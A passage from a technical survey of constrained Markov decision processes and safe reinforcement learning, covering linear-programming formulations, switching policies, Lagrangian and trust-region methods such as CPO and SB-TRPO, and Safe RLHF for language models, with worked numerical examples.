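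Chen and colleagues prove that this approach loses at most λδT/(T + 1) in reward compared with limiting the failure probability directly, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit on unsafe time. The bound therefore grows as the limit becomes harder to meet. Researchers in probabilistic model checking had already found a linear program that avoids this loss.

### Counting each failure once

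The program makes the unsafe states absorbing, so that each run counts at most one failure and the expected count equals the failure probability. The goal states become absorbing too. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s before the run reaches the goal or fails, without discounting. The program is:

maximize Σ x(s, a) P(goal | s, a)

subject to

- Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s that is neither a goal nor unsafe
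- Σ x(s, a) P(unsafe | s, a) ≤ p
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here P(goal | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads directly to a goal state. The first sum is the flow into the goal, which is the probability of success. The second limit caps the flow into the unsafe states. Like the discounted program, this one has one variable per state-action pair.

Without discounting, some visit counts can be infinite. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2007) deals with this by removing every state from which the controller cannot reach any target. The paper considers several absorbing targets, each of which must be reached with at least a given probability, and proves that if any policy meets all these minimums, some stationary policy does too.

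The proof uses the geometry of the linear program. The combinations of probabilities that stationary policies can guarantee form a convex set. If a policy with memory achieved a combination outside this set, then for some choice of weights, its weighted sum of target probabilities would exceed that of every stationary policy. But maximizing a weighted sum is an ordinary MDP problem without constraints, for which some stationary policy is always optimal.

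A *maximum* on the probability of failure is different because a policy can also meet it by never finishing. The program above has no variable for stopping, so it handles this limit correctly only if every policy eventually reaches the goal or fails.

In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues combined limits on probabilities with limits on expected totals. In their example, a machine must complete two jobs, each of which it can run fast or slow. A fast job takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy and fails with probability 0.1. A slow job takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and never fails. If the machine must finish with probability 1 and use at most 20 units of energy on average, the shortest expected time is 6, because both jobs must be slow to stay within the energy limit.

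Combining limits on probability with limits on expected reward creates a loophole. Suppose the controller must behave well with probability 0.999 and earn an expected reward of at least 1,000. If some form of bad behaviour earns reward forever, the controller can choose it in 0.1% of runs. Its expected reward is then infinite and meets any requirement, however poor its results in the other runs. Forejt and colleagues therefore exclude problems in which a controller can meet the probability limits and still collect infinite expected reward.

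### Turning a rule into extra states

Many safety rules concern the order of events, not a single unsafe state. For example, a rule might require a robot to pass an inspection after an alarm before it runs fast again. The robot's present condition may not show whether an inspection is still due, so the model must also record this.

A *finite automaton* provides one. This is a small machine that reads the events of a run and keeps track of the rule's status. For the inspection rule it needs three states:

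- *Clear:* no alarm is waiting for an inspection.
- *Pending:* an alarm has sounded and no inspection has followed.
- *Broken:* the robot ran fast while an alarm was pending.

An alarm moves the automaton from "clear" to "pending", and an inspection moves it back. Running fast while an alarm is pending moves it to "broken", which it cannot leave. In the *product* of the MDP and the automaton, each state pairs a condition of the robot with a status of the rule. Following the rule means avoiding the pairs marked "broken", so the linear program can limit the probability of breaking it. A stationary policy for the product can choose different actions for the same robot condition depending on the rule's status, which makes it a policy with memory in the original model.

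The product of a 1,000-state model with this automaton has up to 3,000 states. Ten separate rules of the same kind multiply the number of states by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Engineers often write rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic. Long formulas in this logic can cause even faster growth. According to Forejt and colleagues, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Etessami and colleagues point out that the model is typically much larger than the rules.

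Some rules apply forever, such as "return to the charging station again and again". The robot's compliance can't be confirmed from any finite part of a run, so the method looks for groups of product states in which the controller can remain forever while keeping the rule. For each combination of rules, Etessami and colleagues add an absorbing state and an action that leads to it. The action is available wherever the controller can guarantee that combination from then on, and taking it commits the controller to doing so. Each infinite-horizon rule then becomes a requirement to reach a target. With k rules, there are up to 2^k absorbing states.

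*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies rules that a finite part of a run can satisfy, such as "visit region A, then region B". The objective and the constraint are both rules of this kind. In the paper's smallest example, a run starts in one of two places with equal probability. The controller has to visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, maximize the probability of reaching a goal that it cannot leave.

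From the first start, one action leads to the goal. The other leads to a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the controller at the start. The checkpoint leads back to the start. The best policy keeps trying to reach the checkpoint and goes to the goal only after visiting it, so the controller must remember whether it has done so. From the second start, the controller must choose between the goal and a checkpoint with no exit, and the best policy chooses the goal with probability 0.2. Overall, the best policy visits a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6.

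Xuan and Wang prove that three modes are enough for such problems. The policy starts in a mixed mode that balances the two rules. Once it has satisfied one rule, it switches to a mode for the other alone. Xuan and Wang compute the best policy of this form with a linear program on the product.

### Avoiding the linear program

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaced the linear program with repeated value iteration. The method gives each requirement a weight and finds the policy with the best weighted sum. This yields an achievable combination of probabilities and a boundary that no policy can cross. The method repeats this with new weights until the combinations and boundaries it has found settle whether the requirements are achievable. Beutler and Ross had used a similar idea for a single limit.

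On a large set of benchmarks, the new method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. It also handles deadlines, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps", by running value iteration for just 100 sweeps. Deadlines are impractical for the linear program because each state would need a step counter. A shield can enforce a limit on the probability of failure without linear programming too, by restricting which actions an agent may take.

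Any method that lists the best trade-offs exactly takes more than polynomial time on some models, because the list can grow faster than any polynomial. Etessami and colleagues constructed models with n states and only two targets whose trade-off curve has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c. They also showed that approximating the curve to any chosen accuracy takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

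### When the best policy has to stop trying

Omidi and colleagues give a three-state example in which stationary policies do badly. A controller can wait, which changes nothing, or try. Each try succeeds with probability 0.08, fails with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Success and failure are both final, and the probability of failure may not exceed 0.1.

Suppose a stationary policy tries with a fixed nonzero probability at every step. However small that probability is, the run eventually ends, and it ends in failure with probability 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The only stationary policy within the limit therefore waits forever and never succeeds. But a controller that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to always try or always wait fails with probability 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

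The gap in success probability can be close to 1. If 1% of endings are failures and the limit is 0.99%, every stationary policy within the limit has no chance of success, while a lottery that picks "always try" with probability 0.99 succeeds 98% of the time.

This does not contradict the theorem of Etessami and colleagues. Their method adds an action for stopping permanently to the model, because waiting forever guarantees that no failure happens. A stationary policy in the extended model can stop permanently with a fixed probability at each step, but the same policy needs memory of whether it has stopped when it runs in the original model.

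Discounting can make a policy appear to meet the risk limit just because its failures are delayed, since later failures count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted program from the earlier sections returns a stationary policy that tries with probability 0.10 at every step. Its discounted risk is 0.1, but its true risk is 0.2. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) therefore warn in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* that solving a series of constrained discounted problems may not lead to an optimal policy.

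Discounting can also misclassify unsafe states as safe. For the pendulum, Omidi and colleagues compared the set of states from which a controller can stay within bounds forever with a published approximation of that set that uses discounting. The approximation included slightly too many states at discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98, and more at 0.97. In the grid model, every policy that starts from one of these extra states has a positive probability of eventually leaving the bounds.

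### Two policies from one solution

The linear program of Omidi and colleagues has two variables for each state-action pair. The first, z(s, a), is the long-run share of time spent on the pair. The second, y(s, a), describes how the system gets from its starting states to its long-run behaviour. With absorbing goal and unsafe states, the long-run share of time in the goal is the probability of success. The program is:

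maximize Σ z(s, a) over goal states

subject to

- Σ_a z(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) z(s′, a′) for every state s
- Σ_a z(s, a) + Σ_a y(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) for every state s
- Σ z(s, a) over all states that are not unsafe ≥ 1 − p
- z(s, a) ≥ 0 and y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

In the three-state example, the long-run shares are 0.5 for waiting, 0.4 for success and 0.1 for failure. The only other positive variable is y for trying, which is the expected number of tries and equals 5.

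The solution gives two stationary policies. The first follows the proportions in y and is for the early part of the run. The second follows the proportions in z and is for the long run. Before each action in state s, the controller switches permanently from the first to the second with probability

z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)),

where z(s) and y(s) are the totals over all actions in s. In the example, the first policy always tries, the second always waits, and the chance of switching before each step is 0.5/5.5, or 1/11. Half of the runs switch before they end, so the probabilities of success and failure are 0.4 and 0.1, the same as with a single coin toss at the start.

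Omidi and colleagues adapted this construction from Krass and Vrieze and proved that it reaches the program's optimum whenever the program has a solution. An earlier reach-avoid method by Ávila and Junca used the same linear program but took only a stationary policy from it, which waits forever in the three-state example.

### A ship, an island and a port

Omidi and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated ship that must reach a port without hitting an island or crossing a river's boundaries. Random winds push it off course. The ship can anchor in one area of shallow water and remain safe permanently. The table gives the outcomes under the optimal switching policy.

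| Permitted risk | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 35% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

The strictest limit has a high cost because the ship meets it mainly by abandoning the trip to port. A 35% limit has no effect, because the policy most likely to reach the port has a risk of only 33.1%.

Omidi and colleagues compared the switching policy with the stationary policy from the same solution at 12 risk limits. The two did equally well at three of them. At the other nine, switching raised the chance of reaching the port by 0.27% to 15.96% in relative terms. The largest relative gain, from 13.8% to 16.0%, came at a permitted risk of 6.78%. The largest absolute gain was about 5 percentage points.

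These gains are much smaller than in the three-state example, and they come partly from using more of the permitted risk. At the risk limit with the largest relative gain, the stationary policy's risk was only 6.25%. Omidi and colleagues also did not search for the best stationary policy, so a different one might have narrowed the gap.

### Is a lottery between two policies safe?

If a designer accepts failure in 10% of runs, a randomized policy that fails in 10% of runs meets the requirement. Before the random draw, everyone near the machine faces the same risk. The outcome would be random even without the draw, because the world is random. Omidi and colleagues add that such policies are simple to compute, analyze and implement.

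The lottery is open to the same objection as the factory robot's single toss. In the three-state example, half of the runs continue with a risk of 0.2, twice the limit. The controller's memory records which runs these are, so an operator who could read it would have good reason to stop them. Random behaviour is also hard to predict. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

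Much of this objection depends on when and how the controller randomizes. The next table compares five policies for the three-state example. The last column gives the highest probability of failure the controller still faces at any point before the run ends, including just after a toss.

| Policy | Success | Failure | Highest remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try with a fixed positive probability at every step | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
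| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss one coin at the start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Stop for good with probability 1/11 before each step | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Try up to six times, then a seventh with probability 0.59, then wait | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last policy, a countdown, performs as well as the lottery, and its remaining risk never exceeds the limit. Without the seventh try, it needs no randomization and still succeeds with probability 0.37. In this example, a designer would have little reason to choose the single toss.

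Some problems have no such alternative. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, a controller makes a single choice. Action *a* is always safe and reaches the target half of the time. Action *b* reaches the target more often but leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the permitted risk is 0.1, the optimal policy chooses *b* with probability 1/4. After it chooses *b*, the risk is 0.4 and nothing can reduce it. As with the two depots, this may suit the owner of a fleet but not a bystander. A designer who wants the limit to hold even after the random choice is made has to choose *a*.

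### Learning to follow rules

Wagner and colleagues extended the approach to unknown dynamics, with automata for both the objective and the constraint. They showed that choosing at random between two stationary policies on the product is always enough to achieve the optimum. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, a single policy without randomization is enough.

The algorithm keeps trying every action in every state, for example by acting at random and restarting periodically. It estimates the dynamics from the observed transitions, solves a linear program for the estimated model and returns the resulting policy. As the data grows, both the constraint violation and the shortfall in the objective shrink to zero with probability 1. This guarantee covers only the returned policies, since random exploration can itself violate the constraint.

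There is also no guarantee after any fixed amount of data. Wagner and colleagues note that earlier work had ruled out such guarantees even for problems without constraints, because a tiny transition probability can completely change what happens over an infinite run. Suppose a machine's idle mode fails with an unknown probability q at each step. If q is 0, the machine can idle forever without failing, but if q is one in a million, it is certain to fail eventually. In the second case, a test of 10,000 steps would show no failure 99% of the time. A longer test could not rule out eventual failure either, because q could be even smaller.

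A designer can avoid this difficulty by assuming a minimum for every nonzero probability in the model. If that minimum is 0.001, about 3,000 steps without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that q is 0. Limiting the length of a run also helps. Over 1,000 steps, a failure probability of one in a million per step adds up to a risk of only 0.1%, so failing to detect it does little harm.

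### Policies without randomization

McMahan argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier to coordinate several agents. But requiring the policy to be deterministic makes the expected-cost problem *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no such algorithm is known. According to McMahan, researchers had known about this hardness for nearly 25 years but still didn't know whether a fast approximation existed.

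For example, a dispatcher sends a robot to site A, B or C with equal probability. Hard work at these sites earns 6, 10 and 12 and causes 1, 2 and 3 units of damage, respectively. Expected damage may not exceed 5/3, so the expected damage at the three sites may add up to at most 5. With randomization, the robot works hard at A and B and two-thirds of the time at C, for an expected reward of 8. Without randomization, the best plan is to work hard at B and C and stand idle at A, for an expected reward of 7.33.

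The randomized plan is easy to find by starting with the site that offers the most reward per unit of damage. The deterministic plan requires choosing a subset of sites, which is the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Fifty sites have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

McMahan's 2024 algorithm looks for the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a required reward, instead of the highest reward within a budget. It adds the required reward to the state. Whenever the controller acts, it assigns a requirement to each possible next state, and these must average at least what it still has to earn. Choosing the assignments is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by considering one next state at a time and rounding the rewards. Because it rounds rewards and not costs, the final policy stays within its budget and loses only a little reward. The running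 time is polynomial in the size of the model and in the inverse of the accepted loss.

### Budgets for individual runs

The same algorithm covers two stricter kinds of budget. An *almost-sure* budget requires the total cost of every run to stay within the limit, except for a set of runs with probability zero. An *anytime* budget requires this of the running total at every step. The difference matters if costs can be negative. For example, if refuelling counts as negative fuel use, a car's total for a trip can be within its tank's capacity even though the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the filling station.

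To enforce either kind of budget, a designer can add the total cost so far to the state. An action is permissible only if every possible outcome leaves some way to stay within the budget. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 10, this multiplies the number of states by about 11. But if each step of a run may add a cost, and the possible costs double from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on, 30 steps can produce about a billion different totals.

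A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run exceeds its budget. If the state includes the running total of costs, the designer can mark every over-budget state as unsafe and use the linear program for the probability of failure. The size of this program depends on the number of possible totals. It stays small in the ordinary failure problem, where the state only has to record whether a failure has happened. With general costs, even finding a policy that meets one chance constraint is NP-hard, as is finding one that meets two almost-sure or two anytime budgets. Of these constraint types, only expected-cost limits become tractable when randomized policies are allowed.

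The 2024 algorithm therefore excludes chance constraints and combinations of several budgets. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers both by allowing a small violation. Its algorithm adds a budget, rather than a required reward, to the state, and the controller divides this budget among the possible next states. In the example with three sites, the best deterministic plan assigns budgets of 0, 2 and 3 to A, B and C, which average 5/3. The algorithm rounds costs, so its policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed its limit by up to a chosen amount ε. With a chance constraint, the probability of spending more than B + ε is at most δ + ε. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid such a violation in general.

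A designer who needs the original limit can subtract ε from it before running the algorithm, but then no policy may meet the tighter limit. The running time is also polynomial only if the number of constraints is fixed. With one constraint, the bound grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of steps. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, these factors alone come to about 10¹⁴ operations, before counting the budget levels.

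## 2017 to 2026: penalties and policy gradients in place of the linear program

The linear programs in the previous sections need either a list of states or well-chosen functions in its place. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, noted that linear programming solves finite constrained MDPs with known models, but that high-dimensional control had no comparable method. Their simulated humanoid robot had 102 state variables. A grid with ten points per variable would have 10¹⁰² states, but the neural network that controlled the robot had about 9,000 weights.

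Such a network takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions. A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much more total reward the action brings than the policy's average from the same state. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with positive advantages become more likely. The method needs a simulator or a real system on which to run the policy, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

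In exchange, the designer gives up linearity. Expected totals are linear in the visit counts but not in the network's weights, so training can end at a policy that is only locally best. Failure to meet the limit in training therefore no longer proves that no policy can meet it.

### Adjusting the price during training

The most common way to add a cost limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which looks for the right price on cost while the policy is still learning:

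1. Set a price λ on each unit of cost, often starting at zero.
2. Improve the policy for the combined reward r − λc with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η (J_cost − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Go back to step 2.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. Methods that update the policy and the multiplier together are called *primal-dual*.

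For the factory robot with a limit of 1, the two speeds are equally good when the penalty weight is 24.96. The table shows the first eight rounds with η = 10, assuming that step 2 always finds the best policy for the current penalty weight.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always fast | 1.53 |
| 2 | 5.3 | Always fast | 1.53 |
| 3 | 10.5 | Always fast | 1.53 |
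| 4 | 15.8 | Always fast | 1.53 |
| 5 | 21.0 | Always fast | 1.53 |
| 6 | 26.3 | Always slow | 0.43 |
| 7 | 20.6 | Always fast | 1.53 |
| 8 | 25.8 | Always slow | 0.43 |

The policy keeps flipping between the two speeds, and no round produces the optimal policy, which runs fast 49% of the time. A smaller step size keeps the penalty closer to 24.96 but does not stop the flipping, because the best policy still switches entirely from one speed to the other at that value.

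The average cost does approach the limit. Each round changes the Lagrange multiplier by η times the excess cost, so the average excess over T rounds is the final multiplier divided by ηT. The multiplier never exceeds about 30 here, so after 100 rounds the average cost is at most 1.03. In the long run, 52% of rounds produce the "always fast" policy, the same share as in the single coin toss described earlier, but each of those rounds exceeds the limit by half.

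### Why prices work in theory

For finite models, linear-programming duality guarantees that the best penalty weight gives a bound equal to the best achievable reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this also holds for continuous states and actions if the rewards and costs are bounded and the problem is strictly feasible.

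The proof of duality uses visit counts. Duality holds if the best reward is a concave function of the cost limit, meaning that a limit halfway between two others allows at least the average of their best rewards. Suppose we average the visit counts of the best policies for the two outer limits. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so some policy has exactly these averaged counts, and its reward and cost are also the averages of theirs.

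A neural network cannot represent every policy. Suppose that for any policy, some choice of weights comes close enough that the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the best bound obtainable with the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB) · ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost of a single step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. For the robot with ε = 0.01, this is (10 + 25) × 0.01/0.1 = 3.5, about 5% of the optimal reward.

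Three gaps remain between this theory and practice:

- The convergence theorem assumes that the learning algorithm always gets within a fixed distance of the best possible combined reward. Policy gradients do not guarantee this for neural networks.
- Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common network policies cannot approximate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A policy with a single peak cannot choose at random between two distinct speeds without often choosing speeds in between.
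- The theorem concerns the value of the dual problem, not the cost of the final policy. At a price of 24.96, the robot's dual value is exactly right, but "always fast" is among the best policies.

### Getting one policy instead of an average

Averaging helps only if it applies to the right quantity. Averaging the robot's visit counts over many rounds gives the optimal policy, but averaging its action probabilities gives a policy that runs fast 52% of the time and has an expected cost of 1.03, slightly over the limit. Averaging neural network weights guarantees nothing in general. A designer could store the network from every round and pick one at random for each run, but each run would then depend on a lottery again.

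*Regularization* avoids the sudden switch between policies by adding a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy then changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier, and at the right multiplier a single policy meets the limit. Because the added term changes the problem, this policy usually earns somewhat less reward than the true optimum. A smaller term reduces this loss but makes the switch sharper again.

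Even when a problem has a single solution, simultaneous updates can circle around it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example whose simplest case has two numbers, x and y. One update changes x to raise the product xy, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but with a step size of 0.1 the distance from it grows by 0.5% per round. An *optimistic* method predicts the next values, then steps from the old point in a direction chosen using those predictions. In a simple version, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per round.

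Developers normally deploy the *last iterate*, the policy that training ends with, rather than an average of the policies from training, so it matters whether the last iterate converges. Li and colleagues prove that their method's last iterate converges to the optimum if each update can choose freely among all policies. With a neural network, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the estimation error and on what the network can represent. Dongsheng Ding and colleagues had already proved last-iterate convergence for constrained MDPs.

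Two other remedies keep the basic method. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues adjusted the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current constraint violation and its trend as well as the accumulated violation. According to Milosevic and colleagues, this reduces oscillation and reaches a feasible policy sooner. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the multiplier part of the state, so one policy can change its behaviour as the multiplier changes during a run.

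### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy only a little at a time. It stays inside a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes, data from the current policy predict the next policy's cost well, so each update can solve

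maximize the expected reward advantage of π

subject to

- J_cost(π_k) + (expected cost advantage of π) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ,

where π_k is the current policy and the averages run over the states it visits. If the update is exact and feasible, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C is only 0.1, that is 140, although a cost of 1 at every step would total only 100. The bound explains why small steps are safe, but it rarely certifies a useful limit.

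CPO's implementation solves an easier problem, with linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If the approximate problem has no solution, a *recovery step* lowers the cost and ignores the reward. CPO also computes a new multiplier at every update, which avoids the delay of gradually adjusting an old one.

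In the tests, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A primal-dual method usually brought the cost to the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. Starting its adjustable penalty at 1,000 prevented this in the simplest tasks but could reduce the reward substantially. With fixed penalties, the results were very sensitive to the penalty's size. For a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

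Milosevic and colleagues later reported that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is near the boundary. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. This property also holds exactly only in theory, and the implementation keeps a recovery step for when estimation errors make the policy unsafe.

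### Splitting the limit among states

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yinlam Chow and colleagues replaced the limit on total cost with a separate condition for each state, so that dynamic programming can again choose actions state by state. The method starts with a policy known to meet the limit and uses it to build a *Lyapunov function* u, an upper bound on cost like those in the section on approximation. In every state s, a new policy's expected immediate cost plus γ times the expected u at the next state must be at most u(s). If u at the starting state is at most the limit, every policy that satisfies these conditions meets the limit.

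Suppose the factory robot begins with the policy "always slow", whose expected cost is 0.43 from the working state and 1.39 from the broken state. The limit of 1 leaves 0.57 to spare. Adding this to both values gives u = 1 and u = 1.96. In the working state, a policy that breaks the robot with probability q at each step must then satisfy

1 ≥ 0.9 × (1 + 0.96q),

so q can be at most 0.116. The robot may therefore run fast with probability 0.44, which has an expected cost of 0.95. Repeating the calculation from this new policy raises the probability to 0.48, close to the optimal 0.49.

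With an exact model, every policy in this sequence is safe. In larger problems the sequence may not reach the optimum, because the conditions exclude some safe policies. The deep reinforcement learning versions estimate u with neural networks, so the conditions hold only approximately and the safety proof no longer applies.

### When the cost limit is zero

The Lagrangian method has a problem when no violation is acceptable. Costs are never negative, so a policy cannot go below a limit of zero, and the Lagrange multiplier can never fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that results then depend heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

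They also show that CPO's recovery steps can sacrifice reward unnecessarily. In their example, an agent earns a reward by entering a second state, where one action can cause harm and another is safe. The best policy enters that state and then acts safely. If the current policy sometimes takes the harmful action, the recovery steps reduce the cost as fast as possible and never make entering more likely, so the agent may end up safe but with little reward.

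SB-TRPO first finds the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It then requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Requiring 100% would essentially give CPO. For finite models and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the best value possible at that cost. The practical version mixes a reward-improving step with a cost-reducing one. It is certain to improve both reward and cost only if the steps are small enough, the gradients are exact and the two goals do not conflict too strongly.

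They trained each method for 20 million steps on simulated robot tasks with five random seeds, and set the other methods' cost limits to zero. Each table cell shows the average reward, counting runs with any violation as zero, followed by the percentage of runs without a violation. TRPO-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method with trust-region updates.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
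| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 0.96, 99% | 11, 81% |
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −1.2, 77% | −0.49, 78% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −1.3, 93% | −0.19, 89% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | −1.3, 86% | 0.09, 79% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | −0.73, 82% | 0.23, 75% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860, 100% | 880, 100% | 72, 60% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | −3.8, 99% | 1.3, 33% |

SB-TRPO usually combined safety with useful behaviour better than the other two. But in the four Push and Goal tasks, 21% to 34% of its runs still had a violation, far from the goal of zero. CPO was safer in three of these tasks, but its rewards there were negative. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards in deployment.

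### Back to visit counts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, again states the constrained problem as a linear program over the occupancy measure, or visit counts. It solves the program with a *stochastic* primal-dual algorithm, which uses random samples. It reports near-optimal rewards, consistent constraint satisfaction and less sensitivity to settings than standard baselines.

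This form has an advantage over the usual Lagrangian method because averaging visit counts is meaningful, while averaging network weights generally isn't. But the combined objective is linear in either the counts or the Lagrange multipliers when the other is fixed, the same structure that made x and y spiral outward. Large problems also require approximating the counts, and errors in flow conservation can again hide a policy's true cost.

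### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards responses that people would prefer. A single preference score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the two separately, then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

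Each prompt is a state and each complete response is a single action, so there are no dynamics to learn. A linear program would still need a variable for every possible response to every prompt, so Dai and colleagues used the Lagrangian method instead.

"Safe RLHF" first requires every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, the paper replaces the requirement with a limit on the average cost. This allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +8 have an average cost of −1.

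"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds of data collection and fine-tuning. On the paper's evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Some of the improvement may come from the new data, since researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses from earlier versions.

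Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values favoured one goal over the other, and even the moderate ones gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. By duality, some fixed penalty would have the same optimal trade-off, so these results are evidence about the difficulty of training, not about what penalties can achieve in principle.

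The constraint is also only as reliable as the cost model, which misjudged the safety of about 15% of test responses in the last two rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a confidence guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

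### What the 2026 analyses prove

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proved global convergence without learned models of the reward or the safety constraint. The method treats a continuing conversation as a discounted constrained MDP and infers differences in value directly from people's choices. For example, if 73% of evaluators prefer one conversation to another, a standard logistic model implies that their values differ by about 1. Evaluators also judge whether individual conversations are acceptable, and the algorithm uses these answers to update the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint.

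The proof assumes that the formula linking values to choices is known, that the problem is strictly feasible, and that there are finitely many states and actions. The policy also has a separate parameter for every state-action pair. Language models have finitely many possible texts, but far too many to store a parameter for each pair.

A primal-dual method can still produce harmful policies on the way to a safe one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore replaced the price with a *log barrier*. For one limit, the method maximizes

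J_reward + η · log(margin),

where the margin is the distance to the limit and η is now the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy back. For the factory robot with η = 1, the best policy runs fast with probability 0.45. Its expected cost is 0.96, and it earns 70.6 instead of 71.6. It needs no flipping between speeds and gives up exactly η in reward.

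In each round, the algorithm estimates the margins from people's judgments and uses the low end of each estimate. It then compares responses from slightly altered policies to find a direction of improvement, and limits the step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within the limits throughout training, including the altered ones. The proof requires:

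- a known starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare
- known bounds on how quickly the values can change with the policy
- a known formula linking values to people's choices
- from any policy near one or more limits, a direction that moves away from all of them at once.

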